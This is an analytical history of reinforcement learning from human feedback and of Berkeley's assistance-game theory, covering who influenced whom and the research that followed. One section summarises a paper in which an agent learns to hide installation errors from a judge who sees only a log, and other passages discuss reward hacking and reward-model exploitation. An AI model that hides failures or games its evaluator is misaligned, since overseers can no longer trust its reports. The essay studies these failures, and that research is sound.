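Christiano never expected the simple version of RLHF to be enough, because people find consequences hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until nobody could stop it. But his proposed remedies, such as iterated amplification, also depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, considered that impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF to overcome this objection.

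When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered having a program supply all the feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of judgements. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. The human judges are the part of the experiments that most resembles Berkeley's picture of a person teaching a machine, and on this account they were included at least partly because Amodei thought they made a better demonstration.

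Christiano doesn't mention Russell, IRL or the assistance game. He also doesn't mention Akrour's or Wilson's group, though his 2017 paper credits them with much of its method. These omissions prove little, because he was discussing whether RLHF had been good for the world and had no need to list intellectual debts. His contrast with formal specification is more informative but ambiguous. The designer of an assistance game writes a prior over reward functions instead of a single function, so Christiano may have had other researchers in mind.

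He had a reason to stress his concern for safety, since he was answering people who thought his work had made AI more dangerous. But he had given much the same motive in essays he wrote before the project, and *Concrete Problems* confirms that he and Amodei had been planning experiments of this kind. His recollection is therefore more reliable than most.

### What his colleagues said

Amodei described the human-preferences paper within weeks of its release, too early for hindsight to shape his account. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk in early July, Amodei says that an intelligent system has to predict its environment, act on its predictions, and pursue complex goals. Researchers had concentrated on prediction and action, he said, because goals such as winning at Go are easy to state. He feared that if work on goals lagged too far behind, people would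 have too little practice at specifying them by the time AI matched human abilities. He gave the paper as an example of the work needed to catch up.

Russell's group at Berkeley and Amodei both started from the difficulty that people can't write down what they want, but they proposed different remedies. Amodei wanted better ways of giving machines goals, and he thought people would learn to do this by trying it on current systems. Russell's group wanted machines that would act on their uncertainty about the goal. A person could have learned about the difficulty from either group, or by trying to write a reward function.

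Later that month, Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that OpenAI's safety team so far was just himself and Christiano. He said Christiano had probably done as much as anyone to promote clear thinking about AI safety and connect it to current systems. Amodei disagreed with people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk mathematically, who thought avoiding disaster might require solving an extremely hard mathematical problem. He wasn't talking about Berkeley, and he was trying to recruit machine learning researchers, who would have liked to hear that their skills were the relevant ones.

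But Dario Amodei described the project the same way years later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he listed it with *Concrete Problems* among the safety work that he and his co-founders had done "with an empirical bent". This empirical attitude also makes Christiano's story about the human judges more believable.

At least three of the six authors seem to have held the worry that motivated the work before the Berkeley theory existed. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, supplies much of the evidence in *What just happened?* (2026). He writes that Shane Legg gave talks warning about the risks of human-level AI before co-founding DeepMind, and that he was an early member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Christiano had been active on the forum since 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013.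 Amodei discussed the subject with the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 2014.

Ngo joined DeepMind only in 2018, so he can't have witnessed Legg's early years there. Still, the dates make it unlikely that Russell's group first persuaded these three that badly specified goals were dangerous. Russell could have strengthened a worry they already had, or made it more respectable among academics. The 2017 authors cited his *Scientific American* article when explaining why the problem mattered.

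### How Hadfield-Menell describes the theory

In 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT gave people a reason to claim credit for RLHF, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games on the podcast AXRP as "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said people could build near-term systems as solutions to assistance games, and he expected some practical benefits. But he said this wouldn't meaningfully reduce the danger from advanced AI, because current inference methods can't keep track of the necessary uncertainty. He thought the theory could show researchers what to aim for and which problems needed work, without giving them a method to follow.

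Hadfield-Menell's own example was recommender systems. Facebook can measure how much people use its site but has no good measure of how much they regret using it. He and his co-authors had collected public information about the changes companies were already making to bring such systems closer to what people value. He thought the theory's contribution was to turn these changes from "features of practice" into something researchers could study. Carroll and Jeon's team later did much the same for the 2017 method, describing an existing technique in Berkeley's terms.

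He also separates information about how the world works from information about what is good, and stresses that people can supply only a limited amount of the second kind. In the backflip experiment, the robot learned how its body moved from about 70 hours of simulated practice and what its trainers wanted from 900 comparisons. If each answer is left or right, it carries at most one bit, so the trainers supplied at most 900 bits, or about 112 bytes.

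Hadfield-Menell also analyzes how people should use such a narrow channel. Suppose a person demonstrates what she wants by walking through a maze. If the robot assumes she is heading for squares she likes, it will learn something useful even if she makes a few wrong turns. The person and the robot could instead agree on a code in which moving right means 1 and staying put means 0. She could then spell out preferences of any complexity, but a robot that misread the code might do the opposite of what she asked. Preference comparisons are more like the ordinary walk than the code, because a judge can pick the better clip without learning a code and an occasional mistake does limited damage. The theory therefore helps explain why comparisons work, though the 2017 team had already found that they work by trying them.

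In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that some of the motivation for the assistance-game paper was not the sort of thing that could get through peer review in 2015. This suggests that he was already developing the theory that year, when Christiano published his first post, so neither man is likely to have needed the other's idea to start. The published paper also understates how much thought about advanced AI went into it.

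Hadfield-Menell was finishing a doctorate on assistance games, and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, was also one of Russell's students. Both had reason to promote the theory, so these modest claims are more credible. Russell's interests are harder to judge. He co-wrote *AssistanceZero*, which presents RLHF as a flawed rival to assistance games. As a critic of RLHF, he has little reason to say his work led to it, so he might well play down a real influence.

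### Whom the histories leave out

Published histories of RLHF differ mostly because their writers wanted to explain different things.

Lambert and colleagues wanted to show which assumptions RLHF had inherited. They begin one line with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh how good or bad an outcome would be together with how likely it was. That line continues through Jeremy Bentham, who thought pleasures and pains could be measured, to Frank Ramsey's first quantitative treatment in 1931 and the utility theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. A second line runs from experiments on animals, where the word "reward" comes from, through control theory to RL. OpenAI's researchers did not need to read the *Port-Royal Logic* to build a reward model, but it is an ancestor in the sense that anyone who gives a number to an answer relies on the idea that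 preferences can be measured.

Lambert and colleagues mention the assistance game only in passing, while discussing whether economists can compare one person's gains with another's. They note that the possibility of such comparisons inspired a line of work on value alignment, and cite the 2016 paper as an example. Lambert's later book on RLHF also gives the Berkeley theory no obvious place.

However, Lambert and colleagues make one claim that could support the Berkeley account, though they don't draw that connection. They write that RLHF for language models originated with the 2018 research programme by Leike's team. That team credited the assistance game with two important insights, so the theory would have directly influenced the work that led to ChatGPT.

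Christiano's chronology makes this route doubtful. He says he planned a language-model version soon after the first project. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later worked on OpenAI's first GPT models, helped him build a prototype on an older type of neural network, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, intending to start with RLHF and go on to debate, and in 2018 he built the larger team that produced the 2019 paper on language models. This work was well under way when Leike's team published their programme in November 2018. Christiano is recalling events more than five years later, and he admits his schedules at the time were about 2.5 times too optimistic, but the order of events doesn't depend on exact dates.

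Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is the best-known popular history. *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview about the book, covers the backflipping robot, the benefits of AI that infers what people are trying to achieve, and why agents should be uncertain. The robot is from the 2017 experiment, and the other two topics are Berkeley's central ideas. All three belong to a single subject, but that doesn't show that they came from a single research programme or that one led to another.

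Ngo's history is about how people who set out to make AI safe came to be responsible for making it more capable, so he concentrates on people inside the companies: Christiano, Amodei, Irving, Leike and Schulman. He dates the start of the shift towards practical work to *Concrete Problems* and Christiano's essays. He doesn't mention Russell's group, perhaps because it didn't build chatbots and so he doesn't hold it responsible.

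| History | Main ancestors named | Assistance games | Older preference-based RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2023) | His own views from 2015, colleagues at OpenAI | Absent | Absent |
| Lambert and colleagues (2023) | Utility theory, psychology, control theory, RL | Cited in passing | Cited through a survey |
| Ngo (2026) | *Concrete Problems*, Christiano's essays | Absent | Absent |

Ngo also argues that the experiments drifted from the theories of the people running them. Christiano had defended iterated amplification largely by arguing that a system trained to imitate people would be safe. Yet the language-model papers that followed all used RL, because it gave better results. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done little differently. If he is right, theory from another institution is even less likely to have dictated the method.

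Ngo overstates this, because Christiano had always presented RLHF as a first step towards more complicated methods that use the same ingredients. Ngo is also deliberately critical. He writes that he doesn't treat people's stated motives as authoritative, and he regrets having once defended OpenAI from criticism.

### Would RLHF have come anyway?

How much any earlier work mattered depends partly on whether other groups would have developed RLHF anyway. If several were bound to, the 2017 paper affected only when RLHF arrived, and the Berkeley theory can have done no more than that. If RLHF depended on a few people who worried about AI, then whatever made them worry and choose this project matters a great deal.

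Christiano thinks others would have developed RLHF without him. In his 2023 defence he wrote that, as time goes on, it becomes "increasingly overdetermined" that people would have developed it. That October, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast credited him with developing RLHF and asked how theoretical research turns into something millions of people use. Christiano replied that RLHF was a very simple idea, and that people probably should have been working on it and probably would have been. He described his own contribution as "mostly a case of acceleration".

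Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Yet no other laboratory focused on capabilities, he said, had built its own RLHF pipeline between the two releases. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between the releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.

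Christiano's main counterexample was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought he would have done "this or something else equally good". Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

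Schulman's case is a poor test for either side. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and worked at the same company as Christiano, so his work can't show what an RL specialist would have done without that influence. Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams that didn't come out of Christiano's circle, which would be a better test.

DeepMind isn't an independent case, because three of the 2017 authors worked there and Ngo reports that Irving led the development of Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot trained with RLHF, after he left OpenAI. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that he hadn't expected the approach to work because it "seemed too easy". This supports Habryka, since it suggests that even the head of a laboratory famous for RL wouldn't have pushed for it. But it is a weak test of what would have happened without OpenAI, because once a method is public, nobody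 else needs to invent it.

The academic record gives more support to Christiano's view. Akrour's group had most of the loop in 2011, and in 2017 two groups of translation researchers independently applied RL to simulated human ratings of text. Someone would probably have combined these ideas with large neural networks, but it is much less certain whether a company would have paid for the labelers and computing by 2022.

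The answer also depends heavily on what counts as RLHF. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and the next version with a reward model and RL. Some commenters called both methods RLHF, though the first had no reward model. Christiano thought that the difference in quality was modest, and that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue.

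Habryka's evidence against this was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess. A third commenter replied that Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models trained without RLHF didn't, which pointed to poor training in general. Companies would almost certainly have trained chatbots on human judgements in some form, since people's ratings are an obvious way to improve a product. The case that they would have used RLHF's particular method is weaker, and Christiano allowed that cruder alternatives might have worked just as well.

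Habryka recalled that, before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF had told him it might not happen without them, though he wasn't sure he remembered his conversations with Christiano correctly. It would be natural for them to change their minds, because researchers have reason to call a project neglected when they want to justify it and inevitable when they are blamed for its effects. Christiano estimates that his work on RLHF and early language models shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days, which is a convenient conclusion for him. ChatGPT's success also suited Habryka's argument, because he had been warning for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI.

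Amodei's comments date from July 2017, before that change of incentives. The blogger asked why anyone needed altruistic reasons to work on this when companies also want AI to do what people intend. Amodei replied that the benefits of safety research come mostly in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. He added that there were more promising directions than researchers, which made the choice of what to explore "highly dependent on what researchers are interested in". He had a team to justify, but he was speaking before anyone knew that RLHF would make money, and his description of the field is closer to Habryka's view than to Christiano's.

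## What the Berkeley theory has contributed since 2017

The Berkeley theory could also have influenced RLHF after the 2017 experiments. Russell's group kept developing the theory, and once RLHF had become the usual way to train chatbots, they could analyse it, try to repair it or offer a replacement. Some of this later work uses the formalism, defining a game with a hidden θ and then solving it or proving something about it. Other work uses only the general idea that a machine should account for its uncertainty about what people want. That idea is much easier to adopt but harder to trace to Berkeley, because Akrour's and Wilson's programs already used it in 2012.

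### Solving larger games

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) sets out in detail a shortcut for solving assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell's thesis later describes. A Bellman update is the step in a planning algorithm that calculates the value of acting now from the values of what can happen later. The algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it already has the robot's response to each possible human action and can calculate the human's best action directly.

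The tests compared the two methods on cooking games with two ingredients. With two possible recipes, the older method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07 seconds. With three recipes, they took 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. With four, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. Extra ingredients slowed both methods more than extra recipes did.

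The new update also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. It needs only a rule that gives the probability that she takes each action, based on the values of all her actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, an exponential rule with β = 2 means she chooses the better one 88% of the time. This partly answers the objection from Leike's team that solving the game means prescribing how the user should behave, because she no longer has to follow a plan exactly. The designer still has to know how she departs from it.

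In some solutions, the human signals that she wants a sandwich by doing nothing on her first turn, which would just waste time if the robot weren't expecting to be taught. Simulated pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught this way, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she ignored the robot's need to learn, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she wasn't. A very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people teach robots this way.

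In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe computing the best strategies during play as intractable in general. They identify a class of games in which one well-chosen human action reveals the goal, so the robot can plan the rest as if it had known the goal all along. They demonstrate this on a simple block-building task.

### A Minecraft assistant

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues scaled assistance games up much further. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The player can see the blueprint but the assistant can't. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The player and the assistant both get +1 for each correct change to the building and −1 for each wrong one, whoever makes it.

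Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The assistant could build a house when it knew the blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden it learned to do almost nothing. A block placed at random is nearly always wrong, so early in training the assistant mostly learned that building loses points. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building.

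The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the Go and chess program that simulates many sequences of moves before choosing one. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next, and the search uses both predictions. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the network predicts a 30% chance that a stone block is right, placing it has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the assistant is better off doing something else. At 70%, the expected reward is +0.4. Uncertainty about the reward therefore affects what the assistant does during the task, which was not true of the 2017 agents.

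The search also needs a realistic model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included an expert helper. A model that only imitated these people built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. Models trained only to earn reward built much faster than people. The best model combined imitation with planning.

They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of building a chatbot. These are averages over games with the simulated player:

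| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what builders do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Human participants took significantly fewer actions when building with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had built some walls too high, for example, a player broke one block and it removed the other extra blocks.

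These results are weaker evidence against RLHF than the paper's framing suggests, because none of the rivals was trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for chatbots compares single responses, and that people can't easily judge whether one step to the left is better than one step up. But the 2017 method compared clips lasting more than a second, partly because single steps are hard to judge, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't try that. The fine-tuned rival also had only the nine sessions with an expert helper to imitate, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation.

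A more basic difference is that the training program has the blueprint and can score every block. RLHF exists because most tasks have nothing like a blueprint to score against. The Minecraft experiment therefore shows that planning under uncertainty about a goal can scale a long way, but not where the goals and scores would come from in other tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an answer for language models, which they leave to future work. A large collection of written task descriptions would replace the blueprints, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would know the task, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. For programming, hidden tests could serve as the judge. But if the judge is a language model, the assistant might learn to exploit the judge's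 mistakes, much as RLHF agents exploit a reward model's mistakes.

### A judge who sees only the log

Russell and Dragan also worked on diagnosing problems with RLHF itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when human judges see only part of what an agent did.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, the software that lets programs use the card. The judge sees only a log. The agent can install CUDA normally, in which case the log records any error, or add a command that hides errors. Working drivers add 1 to the reward and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further amount, here 1.

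Suppose the installation works half the time. If it fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only the drivers. The judge can't tell whether the agent stopped there, which would be worth 1, or hid a failure, which would be worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If she thinks these equally likely, she values this log at −2.

| What happened | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
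| Failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

The honest agent is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the judge values it correctly. The agent that hides errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but to the judge it appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF trains the agent to do what looks best to the judge, so it learns to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. With these numbers, the judge would have to be more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure for RLHF to favor honesty.

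Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1. A judge who is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure values stopping there at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. An honest attempt at CUDA is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the judge can see this. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the judge then won't suspect it of hiding a failure. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done.

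Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF and the true goal favour different behaviour, the behaviour RLHF favours must show at least one of these two failures. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, a log that depends only on what happened, and a judge who follows the usual exponential choice rule. Real judges are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The result also covers direct preference optimization, a popular alternative to RLHF that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

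They also tested a repair in which the learning algorithm is given what the judge believes when she sees each log. This led to the right behaviour in three of four small test cases, one of them by luck according to their own theory. It failed in the first example above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of the two. Those choices are therefore consistent with her liking errors to be hidden. In real use, nobody would know the judge's beliefs exactly.

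The analysis by Lang and colleagues is probably the theory's clearest contribution to understanding RLHF, though it draws less on the assistance game than on the later scheme by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, which treats all feedback as choices. In that scheme a rule translates each option into behaviour, and here the judge's belief serves as that rule. Lang and colleagues describe RLHF as a special case of assistance, but their proofs don't involve solving a game. OpenAI had already reported the problem in 2017, when a simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object, and Lang and colleagues cite that report. They defined the failure precisely and showed that more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

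### Several reward models instead of one

RLHF for language models mostly uses a single reward model, which gives a score but no estimate of how reliable that score is. Researchers have tried to reintroduce uncertainty estimates by training several reward models, as the 2017 team did.

The early results were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles of models to judge summaries and used them to choose which comparisons to learn from. None of their selection methods did significantly better than random choice. In a test with known right answers, the correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too alike because all started from the same pre-trained language model. Gleave, who was at Berkeley, did the work as an intern at DeepMind with Irving,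 who had led OpenAI's first language-model experiments.

Ensembles worked better for preventing reward hacking. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of five reward models. Suppose all five score an ordinary answer at 1, while a strange answer gets 5 from one model and 0.5 from each of the others:

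| Rule | Ordinary answer | Strange answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1.4 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | −0.22 |

One mistaken model can determine the combined score when scores are averaged, but not under the two cautious rules. The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the result by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With RL, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization completely. A single model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the final answers worse.

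Taking the lowest score is close to the worst-case planning that inverse reward design used in Lavaland. David Krueger, one of Coste's co-authors, had also co-written the 2018 research programme that cited inverse reward design, so he could have made the connection. But Coste and colleagues say they were inspired by wider machine learning research showing that combined estimates are more robust, and they cite standard work on optimisation for the worst-case rule. The idea was available from several sources, as it had been in 2017.

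The limits of ensembles also resemble a limit of the Berkeley theory. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes every model made the same mistake. Ensembles of separately pre-trained models did better than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that models with different random seeds can still share the errors that training exploits. Hadfield-Menell's coffee robot had a similar weakness because its model left out the calorie budget.

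Another obstacle is the computing power that ensembles need, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes as prohibitive for large models that learn from feedback as they train. It instead proposes a single reward model that also estimates how far off each of its scores might be. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the score with a full probability distribution, then using a formula to turn the distribution into one number for training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty into the training objective. Its review of earlier work traces the concept of reward hacking to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the remedies to ensembles, Bayesian methods and cautious objectives, without mentioning the assistance game or inverse reward design.

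All of this is uncertainty about how judges in general would score an answer, and it affects only training. The finished assistant can be just as confident as before when it talks to a particular person, and even a perfect reward model wouldn't show which pie Alice wants.

### Assistants that ask

Research on clarifying questions is closer to Berkeley's version of uncertainty. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to choose between answering an ambiguous question, giving several answers, and asking what the user meant. Developers set a penalty for each option, and the model writes out an estimate of which will earn the most reward before it chooses.

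Suppose a question has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Guessing the likelier meaning is worth 0.6 on average. If asking the user first reduces the value of a correct answer by 0.3, asking is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask. If asking reduces it by 0.5, the assistant should guess. The same calculation applies to waiting for a human in the off-switch game. The method averages over the possible meanings during training, so the model can learn when to ask without keeping an explicit probability distribution over what the user wants.

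Other researchers have only recently adopted the formalism itself. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) says that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. It attributes this to traditional games having a fixed list of goals, while real users have changing goals that they express in ordinary language. Its method maintains and updates a set of written guesses about what the user wants. In three test domains, this matched users' preferences better than relying on the conversation alone.

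*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) goes further in treating the conversation as an assistance game. The user's intention, written in plain language, is θ. A language model predicts how a user with each intention would behave, and the assistant plans against these predictions. For realism, a different model simulates the user in the test, so the assistant's picture of the user is never exactly right. This is a sensible precaution given Hadfield-Menell's result on mismatched plans, though a simulated user may still be easier to predict than a real one.

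In these two papers, the assistance game affects what the system computes, so it is more than a description. However, the papers concern how an assistant reasons while it works, and their methods would be used alongside RLHF rather than replace it.

### From CHAI to DeepMind

Former CHAI researchers could also have brought the theory into the laboratories. Rohin Shah did his doctorate at CHAI and then joined DeepMind. He said on TalkRL that he didn't plan any more technical research on the mathematics of assistance, because finding algorithms to optimise it directly seemed a less valuable use of his time. But he still thought that AI systems should reason in the way the theory suggests, and said he would keep pushing for this in DeepMind's projects.

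Shah wanted to get there through human feedback. He thought the people who judge an assistant should reward it for asking when something important is unclear, and accept a guess when little depends on the answer. He also wanted to make the judges more capable, for example by showing them how a model reaches its decisions or by having other AI systems search for inputs on which it behaves badly. That plan resembles Christiano's and Leike's more than the assistance game, and Shah himself separated the two approaches. At Berkeley he had studied how a robot could infer preferences from the state of a room, such as concluding from unbroken vases that people want them whole. He said this work fitted a plan in which the machine keeps an explicit distribution over reward functions, and was less relevant to the plan he now favoured.

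The theory clearly influenced Shah's aims, but the interview records what he intended to do, not what DeepMind later told its judges to reward.

Shah, Russell, Dragan and Abbeel also helped organise BASALT, a competition that tested methods of learning from human feedback. Entrants trained Minecraft agents for tasks with no reward function, such as making a waterfall and taking a picture of it. They could use demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or hand-written rules. The winning team relied heavily on hand engineering, and a team with a more general learning method came close behind. BASALT gave researchers a common test for methods like RLHF, but entrants didn't need to use the assistance game.

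Anca Dragan, a co-author of the original assistance-game paper, became head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The papers she has since published on the theory still came from Berkeley. *AssistanceZero* lists all its authors at Berkeley. Laidlaw and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, through its grant to CHAI, for funding.

Google trained Gemma 3, a released model, using a relative of reward-model ensembles. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls the technique "weight averaged reward models" and attributes it to Ramé and colleagues rather than to the Berkeley researchers. Averaging the weights of several networks produces one network, which takes little computation to run and tends to be more robust. But that network gives only one score, so the assistant's training can't use any disagreement between the original models.
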